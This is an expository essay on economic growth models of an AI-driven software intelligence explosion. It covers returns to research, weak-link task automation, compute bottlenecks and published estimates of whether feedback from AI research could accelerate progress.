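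The European Commission asked 25 experts for a response. In their report, *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann 2004), they shared much of the American optimism about what the technologies could do but objected to the programme's aims. They argued that people choose the goal towards which technologies converge, whether that is improving human performance or, in one of their examples, "battlefield domination". They wanted Europe to choose its goals publicly, involve social scientists from the start, and keep the work strictly separate from military ambitions. They also wanted engineering "for" the mind and body, such as medical self-monitoring, instead of engineering "of" them, such as implants that enhance healthy people. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, people came to see this as the official EU approach, although some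 Commission staff pursued quite different ideas.

In growth theory, the counterpart to Nordmann's point about goals is that technologies can combine to make a very useful product without speeding up research. Better hip implants, for example, draw on materials science, medicine and computing but do little to help anyone invent the next implant. A technology contributes to a takeoff only if something it produces goes back into research.

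### The candidates

The technologies on these lists differ in what they contribute to further research and in how long each feedback cycle takes. The times in the table are rough, and those for molecular manufacturing and brain emulation are for proposed technologies.

| Technology | What returns to research | Time around the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | instruments, computers and more molecular factories | about an hour to copy a factory; unknown for improving the design |
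| Biological enhancement of intelligence | more able researchers | 25 years or more |
| Brain-computer interfaces | faster exchange between researchers and computers | several years per generation of implant |
| Brain emulation | digital researchers | possibly minutes to copy one; unknown for improving one |
| Automated laboratories | experimental results | hours to weeks |
| AI | predictions, software and research labour | hours or days for an experiment, months for a new model |

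**Molecular manufacturing** would use tiny machines to position reactive molecules precisely and build products, including more such machines. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea in the 1980s, estimated in *Nanosystems* (1992) that a desktop factory could make its own weight in products in about an hour. If the products were more factories, one kilogram would become about 17,000 tonnes in a day, given enough energy and raw material. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that cells already build proteins molecule by molecule, though cells work in water and with a narrow range of materials. In 2026 scientists can move single atoms under a microscope and fold DNA into complicated shapes, but nobody has built anything close to a general-purpose molecular factory. Fast copying also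 wouldn't guarantee fast discovery, because copying a factory doesn't improve its design.

**Biological enhancement** has the slowest feedback loop. Companies in the United States already offer prospective parents genetic scores that claim to predict the intelligence of their embryos. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic data could increase the gain, but a child born in 2026 is unlikely to do research before about 2050. Some writers have proposed breeding several generations of embryos in the laboratory from stem cells, which would shorten the genetic part of the loop to months or years, though the last generation would still have to grow up and go to school.

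**Brain-computer interfaces** that read signals from the brain mostly serve people with paralysis. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer talk intelligibly, at 62 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy researcher would gain nothing from the same device. Even a much faster device might not help much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people typing, speaking or playing video games convey only about 10 bits of information a second, far less than their senses take in. If the speed of thinking limits that rate, a faster interface won't raise it. An implant that improved memory or reasoning could do more, but no existing device does this in healthy people.

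**Brain emulation** would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. An emulated researcher could be copied, so one trained mind could add thousands of researchers to the feedback loop. The main obstacle is creating the first emulation. In 2024, scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map is also not enough to predict behaviour. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

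**Automated laboratories** already exist and directly address Weitzman's limit, because they test combinations. In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, choosing each batch based on the results so far, and had found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. Judging the results can be harder than producing them. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, but other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Most such laboratories handle a narrow range of procedures, and robots can't make cells divide faster. Robots that build more robots and laboratories would create a separate feedback loop through manufacturing.

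**AI** contributes to its own development more directly than the other technologies do. A program that writes better code, or suggests a better way to train a neural network, is already doing AI research. The feedback loop is also short, because a small training experiment takes hours or days and doesn't require chemicals, patients or children. AI developers in 2026 routinely use their own models for programming and experiments, but it is much harder to determine how much this speeds up progress.

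### Which forecasts have held?

The expectation that these fields would advance one another has held up best in biology. Gene sequencing produces far more data than anyone could read without computers, and AlphaFold2 turned such data into predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In late 2023, regulators approved the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Nordmann gave the example of combining nerve cells with artificial sensors to restore some sight. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with a light-sensing chip under the retina had a meaningful improvement in vision.

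Forecasts about enhancing healthy people have mostly failed. Brain implants haven't transformed factory work, and nobody can take in a book all at once. Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to be in use against poverty and disease by the 2020s. The 2002 report also predicted that widespread ethical consensus would accompany the ability to control human genetics. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, his work was widely condemned as unethical.

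Convergence has also been lopsided, with computing changing biology, materials science and neuroscience much more than any of them has changed computing. The exception is chipmaking, which is nanotechnology by any ordinary definition. Jones writes that the machines that print circuits onto chips weigh 180 tons and use parts from 5,000 suppliers, including extraordinarily smooth mirrors. Better chips run the software that helps engineers design such machines, so information technology and nanotechnology do form a loop, though a very different one from the self-copying factories that Drexler imagined.

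### Why most models centre on AI

Current takeoff models concentrate on AI partly because its feedback loop is short. Suppose embryo selection made research 10% more productive every 25 years and AI made it 1% more productive every month. If the gains compound, embryo selection would take about 180 years to double research productivity, while AI would take less than six, even though each AI gain is a tenth as large.

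Another reason is that AI supplies research labour, which every field uses. A better microscope helps biologists, but a system that can reason about experiments could help biologists, chemists and the engineers who design microscopes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. On this view, many of the other candidate technologies become products of an AI takeoff. Cheap research labour might speed up work on brain emulation or molecular manufacturing, which could then strengthen the feedback. Several loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth might also do so together, since their contributions add up under Cunningham and colleagues' rule.

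Modellers also choose AI because they can measure it. There are estimates of the computing power used in training and of algorithmic efficiency, but there are no comparable data on molecular factories because none have been built. This is a good practical reason, but other technologies may still matter, and a model fitted only to AI software could miss a breakthrough in one of them.

AI's advantage is also uneven across fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains where researchers can progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Weitzman's queue of untested combinations explains much of the difference. AI can shorten the queue by reliably predicting which drug molecules will fail, but it lengthens the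 queue if it only proposes more of them. The molecules that remain still have to go through clinical trials.

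## What changes when machines do the research

In Jones's equation, people supply the research effort, and better technology does not increase their number. AI systems that could do the whole job of an AI researcher would change this, because better software would let the same chips run more copies of them. Kremer's loop between ideas and population weakened when richer people stopped having larger families. AI could restore that loop, with the number of copies growing instead of the human population.

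Recent models express this link in one short equation. Let $C$ be the computing power that a developer uses to run AI researchers, and let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling $A$ halves the computing power each researcher needs. With suitable units, research effort is

$$L = CA$$

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

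Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same move decades ago in models of faster computer chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, $C$ is a constant and this is the growth equation with an exponent of

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Better software adds researchers, which raises the exponent by $\lambda$, and uses up the easier discoveries, which lowers it by $\beta$. The exponent is above 1 when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently when the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1. The growth rate then rises with no additional chips or people, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. At $r = 1$ growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls.

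The US economy as a whole, with an $r$ of roughly 0.25 to 0.3, would fall far short of this threshold. The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI software responding to research much better than ordinary productivity does.

### How quickly the acceleration builds

Suppose AI has taken over the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. In the table, $\lambda$ stays at 0.6 and $\beta$ varies.

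| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.6$ | $\beta = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$ | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent, $p$ | 1.1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 111% |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. In the first column, the equation reaches infinity after 14.9 years, but the early acceleration is mild. The fifth doubling ends after 4.4 years, about seven months earlier than it would under steady exponential growth. An $r$ slightly above 1 is enough for an explosion in the mathematical sense, but people might not notice it during the first few years.

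How sharply growth accelerates depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as well as on their ratio. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a much faster case. It averages the estimates for three areas of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and gets $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The ratio is about 1.4 and the growth exponent is 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. At that point, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

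A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers working at once make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they duplicate one another's work. Halving both parameters leaves $r$ unchanged but stretches the 17 months to about 32. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, has default values of 0.4 for $\lambda$ and 0.32 for $\beta$. Its $r$ of 1.25 is not much lower than Chan and colleagues' value, but the tenfold speed-up would take more than six years if the first doubling took the same time. Software would by then have to be about three trillion times as efficient as at the start, and it might well reach some limit first.

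### The jump when automation arrives

The threshold describes what happens after AI takes over research. The takeover itself can suddenly raise research effort, and the resulting speed-up doesn't require $r$ to be above 1.

In the example with $r = 0.8$, suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten. Because $\lambda$ is 0.6, the rate of progress rises fourfold, and the first doubling takes 3 months instead of 12. Ten doublings then take 4.2 years, compared with 7.5 years at $r = 1.2$ without the jump in effort. But each doubling still takes 11% longer than the one before, and progress falls back to its original pace after almost seven years. A burst of rapid progress just after automation would therefore be weak evidence of an explosion. Better evidence would be later doublings that kept getting shorter with no new chips.

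The jump could be much larger than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (pieces of text) a day with its models. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all of its computing power for this research.

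Even if the number is right, the speed-up depends heavily on how well so many researchers could work in parallel. A 4,000-fold increase in effort would speed up progress about 145-fold if $\lambda$ is 0.6, but only 25-fold if it is 0.39, the value Erdil and colleagues found for computer chess. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year and on gradual changes in the workforce. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give the initial speed-up and the diminishing returns to parallel labour each a parameter separate from $r$.

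### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the threshold to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed AI systems had automated all of AI research and asked whether the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. For several areas of AI software, they compared how fast efficiency doubled with how fast research inputs grew. Their values of $r$ ranged from about 1 to 4, and they concluded that the feedback could be strong enough for a runaway process. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings would take ten years if $r$ is 1 and 3.6 years if $r$ is 4.

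Erdil and colleagues found that this simple ratio overstated $r$ almost threefold for the chess program Stockfish because growth wasn't steady. AI research has been expanding too quickly to assume steady growth there either.

Eth and Davidson also measured efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model. The equation $L = CA$ depends instead on the computing power needed to run one, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips. Research might not reduce the two at the same rate.

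Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure the cost of running models, mainly from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After he removes the effect of better hardware, the price decline implies that efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period, he combines it with three lower estimates based on training, which brings the figure down to 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency growth factor by the logarithm of the staff growth factor gives an $r$ of 1.07.

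| Estimate | Software | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

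Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The rows are not fully independent, because several draw on the same data about AI progress. Chess has by far the best records, and it is the only case with a central estimate below 1. It may be a poor guide to AI research in general, because Stockfish's developers were improving a mature program with one narrow goal.

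The measure of research effort matters as much as the measure of efficiency. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If the number of authors grows more slowly than the true research workforce, perhaps because companies publish less of their work, dividing by that growth rate makes the estimate of $r$ too high.

### Which input deserves the credit?

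AI companies bought far more computing power while they were hiring more researchers. If the extra chips produced some of the progress that these estimates credit to people, the estimated $r$ is too high for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

Chan and colleagues explain one way this could happen. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, improves efficiency a great deal in large training runs but only slightly in small ones. It was a research advance, but a laboratory that had never bought more chips would have gained little from it. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, which can help them discover improvements.

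Growth figures in an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum show how large the error could be. According to the summary, software improves about 3-fold a year, while staff grows 2.3-fold and computing power 3.7-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 1.1, 0.85 and 1.3. If all the software progress comes from researchers, $r$ is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

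Now suppose that computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third. Total input has grown by $\frac{2}{3} \times 1.3 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.85 = 1.15$ a year, so the returns to both inputs together are 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour can grow. Doubling labour alone has a third of the effect of doubling both inputs, so the relevant $r$ is about 0.32, close to the value for the US economy. On these growth figures, labour would have to make up at least 84% of research input for $r$ to reach 1.

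The calculation depends on those shares, which nobody has measured well, and assumes they stay constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their model but hardly at all in another.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates of $r$ cover only the first and largest stage of training. They omit later training and better software tools for models to use, both of which have made AI systems more useful. Counting these would raise the measured rate of software progress, and therefore $r$. Researchers might also learn to use fewer or smaller experiments once computing power became the scarce input.

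More years of the same data would help little while chips and staff keep growing together. Ho and Whitfill instead propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. An AI company could do this now. Until one publishes the results, the estimates show that an $r$ above 1 is possible for AI software, but not that it is likely when the number of chips is fixed.

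### More researchers or better ones?

When $A$ doubles in these models, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each as capable as before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

Modellers find it more practical to model efficiency than intelligence because efficiency has a natural unit and intelligence doesn't. Ord also regards the result as a rough lower bound. AI researchers could spend part of their effort on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever it helped more than making them more efficient.

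The bound holds only if the rest of the model is right, including its assumption that extra copies are as useful as $L = CA$ implies. Tadepalli objects to that assumption with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only the total quantity of research labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

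The objection implies that gains in intelligence are more valuable than the equation allows, which Chan and colleagues list among the reasons the true $r$ might be higher. But it also implies that additional copies are less valuable, and those copies drive the acceleration. If a million mediocre AI researchers can't solve a problem that needs one exceptional researcher, a labour explosion could stall at that problem, and the supposed lower bound would be too high.

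Chan and colleagues show that the same equation can describe better researchers if $A$ stands for training efficiency. A developer with a fixed number of chips could then use each improvement to train a more capable system instead of running more copies. If doubling training efficiency makes each AI researcher as productive as two of the old ones, research effort is again proportional to $A$ and the threshold is still $r = 1$. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable, and no experiment has established how much more research a more capable model can do.

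Tadepalli's own model separates the two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own returns, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. Rising capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour.

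Capability looks like the easier condition to meet. Tadepalli estimates it from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which has grown rapidly, and gets returns of 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain. He drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

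His definitions still don't capture everything people mean by intelligence. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, he counts this as higher efficiency, because he treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower price. This is more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole, but it leaves out tasks where no number of adequate attempts can match a brilliant one.

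### The threshold as a reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, states the threshold in a form that doesn't require AI to do all the research. His recursive reproduction number is

$$R = \frac{\text{gain in research productivity} \times \text{share of the gain that survives}}{\text{rate at which research gets harder}}$$

The first quantity is how much a small improvement in AI would raise later research productivity if nothing reduced the gain. The second is the fraction of that gain left after people and machines have tested the results, approved them and built them into a new system. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when $R$ is above 1 and shrinks when $R$ is below 1.

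The model with $L = CA$ is a special case in which the whole gain survives. A 1% rise in $A$ then adds enough labour to speed up research by $\lambda$%, but also makes research $\beta$% harder, so $R$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, which is $r$. If $r$ is 1.2 but only half of each gain survives, $R$ is 0.6 and progress slows. More than about 83% of the gain would have to survive to keep $R$ above 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition. Their total elasticity is 1.1 when $r$ is 1.2, but the two measures cross 1 at the same point.

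The name comes from epidemiology, where a reproduction number below 1 means that an outbreak dies out. AI software, by contrast, keeps improving when $R$ is below 1, but at a falling rate unless people or chips are added.

In Burtsev's basic model, more spending and more chips speed up research without changing $R$, so fast progress is not evidence that $R$ is above 1. Conversely, a process whose $R$ has just risen above 1 can look like ordinary growth for some time. To find out whether $R$ is above 1 for AI research, we need to measure separately how much each new system helps to build the next and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

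An industry can also sustain an acceleration that no single company in it could sustain alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an $R$ of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, software and departing staff. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration. Estimates from a single company's internal data could miss the effect of these exchanges.

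## Tasks and inputs that hold research back

The equation $L = CA$ applies once AI can do a researcher's whole job. But research involves many tasks, and AI systems learn to do some long before others. A language model might write the code for an experiment in minutes while people still need a week to decide which experiment is worth running. How much this speeds up the project depends on whether extra work on the quick tasks can make up for the slow ones.

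### When every task is needed

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which people do some tasks and machines do the rest. Automation moves a task from people to machines. Every task is necessary, and extra output from one does little to make up for missing output from another. They call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest tasks limit total output.

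The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 buys about 5% more computing power per researcher, and one with a $\sigma$ of 2 buys about 20% more. When $\sigma$ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one input leaves output finite, and an input that gets cheap and plentiful takes a shrinking share of total spending. When $\sigma$ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

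In 1967, the economist William Baumol described what is now called Baumol's cost disease. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity grows more slowly, take up a larger share. Overall growth then depends increasingly on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

Their model can therefore combine near-complete automation with ordinary growth. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year. They do half of all tasks after 34 years and 90% after 114, but output still settles into steady exponential growth. In one of their examples, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do falls towards zero. When machines automate research, the remaining human tasks can likewise prevent explosive growth by holding back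 the production of ideas.

### How high is the ceiling?

Suppose machines can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks and there is no limit on how much machine labour is available. All the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. Total research effort, compared with what the same people could do without machines, can then rise no higher than

$$\text{ceiling} = (1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

In the simplest case, $\sigma = 0$, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If a project takes ten hours of work and machines do nine of them at no cost, people can finish ten times as many projects. A higher $\sigma$ raises the ceiling because researchers can replace some of the scarce human work with more automated work, for example by running many simulations instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

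| $\sigma$ | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, automating the first half of the tasks can raise research effort at most fourfold, while going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum possible effort a hundredfold. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from automating the last tasks.

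Approaching the ceiling also takes a lot of machine labour. In the version of the model that Tadepalli uses, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of tasks automated, machine labour equal to 81 times the human workforce raises research effort 50-fold, which is half the ceiling. Machine labour equal to 1,000 times the workforce raises it about 93-fold. Because of duplication, a 100-fold rise in effort makes discoveries arrive only about 16 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.6.

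### Weak links and economic growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links would make any growth explosion slow. Their March 2026 draft, which they describe as preliminary, sets $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. The studies they cite on how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for $\sigma$ because the measured values include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. They also cite the history of computers: a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This fits a $\sigma$ below 1, which implies that an input's share of income falls as the input becomes abundant.

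At $\sigma = 0.3$, total output would rise by only a little under a fifth even if AI became infinitely good at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. This assumes the rest of the economy stays the same, including the number of people working in it. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the gain would be closer to 80%.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have missed at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

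They then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. One calibration continues the historical pattern for private business, while the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business pattern | Computer industry pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity growth minus human productivity growth, on a given task | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
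| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Under the private business pattern, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them. Jones (2026) illustrates this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, though a person still has to decide which one to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

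The slow forecast is less secure than it looks. If the true rate of past automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machine and human productivity growth falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The private business calibration also lies very close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti approximate the total strength of the feedback by

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

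where $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, and growth is explosive when $\Phi$ is above 1. With $\sigma = 0.3$, an $x$ of 1.7% gives a value just below 1, and an $x$ of 4% gives about 2. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the private business pattern would give 1.3 and growth would eventually explode there too.

### If automation is fast

The ceiling grows at a rate of $x/(1-\sigma)$. At $\sigma = 0.3$ and the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, it rises by about 2.4% a year. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling would rise 2.7-fold a year. Weak links therefore slow growth only while machines take them over slowly.

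Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives largely to weak links. But much of the disagreement is about the speed of automation. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones and to the paper, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario in the version of the paper discussed there reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor attributes the difference mainly to automation coming earlier than Jones assumes.

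The history of automation is a better guide to the whole economy than to AI research. Past automation usually meant designing, building and installing a new machine for each task, and much of the remaining human work, such as rewiring a building or caring for a confused patient, is physical. AI researchers work mostly on computers, so a new model could take over many of their tasks within months. Jones and Tonetti also use a $\beta$ of 3, which comes from data on the US economy. For both reasons, their simulations are weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, although the ceiling formula still applies.

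### Can researchers replace computing power?

A shortage of computing power could limit AI research, as a shortage of researchers could, because researchers test their ideas by training models. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. They might instead design better experiments, or learn the same things from smaller ones.

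In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu model a world where AI is already a perfect substitute for human researchers. They show that whether an intelligence explosion follows depends heavily on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power.

- If $\sigma$ is above 1, computing power is no obstacle in the long run, and an explosion requires only that $r$ exceed 1.
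- At exactly 1, labour's contribution shrinks to its share of research input, which raises the threshold. If that share is one-third, $\lambda$ has to be more than three times $\beta$.
- If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative $\beta$, meaning that research gets easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

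A $\sigma$ below 1 can still allow a large temporary acceleration. Suppose computing power initially makes up two-thirds of research input. Unlimited labour then raises total research input by a factor of at most 1.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, about 5 if it is 0.8, and about 38 if it is 0.9.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. $\sigma$ measures how strongly a company that minimises its costs will increase its computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing.

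Whitfill and Wu estimated a $\sigma$ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they used total research computing power as the input, which would mean that labour and computing power replace each other easily. But frontier AI models grew enormously over this period, so an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 might reveal little about a model in 2024. They also measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, and this gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative $\sigma$ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

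The results conflict because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the relevant input is calculations, they bought more of something as it got cheaper, which suggests easy substitution. If it is frontier experiments, they kept buying something as it got more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

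The data aren't good enough to show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing power, so they set it at one-third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company had the computing power to run, so the estimate near zero contains no independent information about how many they ran. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three. Headcounts also included staff outside research, and some of the wage figures came from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge these problems and treat both results with caution.

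Better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let the company train a better frontier model on the same chips, and experiments have to keep up with that model. Algorithmic progress therefore doesn't automatically relax the compute constraint on research. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand times as many as they could at full scale with the same compute. That would be a large one-off gain. The constraint would relax permanently only if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

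A shortage of good training data could also limit progress, because better algorithms may add little to a model that has nothing new to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues note the counterargument that most past algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli derives his two conditions, on efficiency and capability, by applying the task model to AI research itself. Suppose 1% more technology raises efficiency by $\eta$% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$%. An explosion then requires

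$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The left-hand ratio is the returns to research for efficiency, and the right-hand ratio is the returns for capability. Each time cumulative research input doubles, both the supply of machine labour and the ceiling on research effort have to more than double.

| | Baseline returns | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
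|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | | | 49% |

At baseline, doubling cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. The efficiency condition alone failed in 37% of the simulations, the capability condition alone in 7%, and both in another 7%.

To estimate capability, he converted test results into a share of research tasks. He started with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In the data he uses, this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He then used the distribution of working time across task lengths in METR's test suite to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He counted only 46% of the horizon's growth, because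 the rest came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the number of chips were fixed. On these figures, better software alone removes about 69% of the remaining human work in AI research each year.

Tadepalli differs from Jones and Tonetti far more in this automation rate than in his view of weak links. Their rate for private business, 1.7% a year, is about a fortieth of the rate he uses for AI research. He uses a $\sigma$ of 0.61 and they use 0.3, but his baseline still gives capability returns of about 1.9 with their value, and about 1.35 even with $\sigma = 0$.

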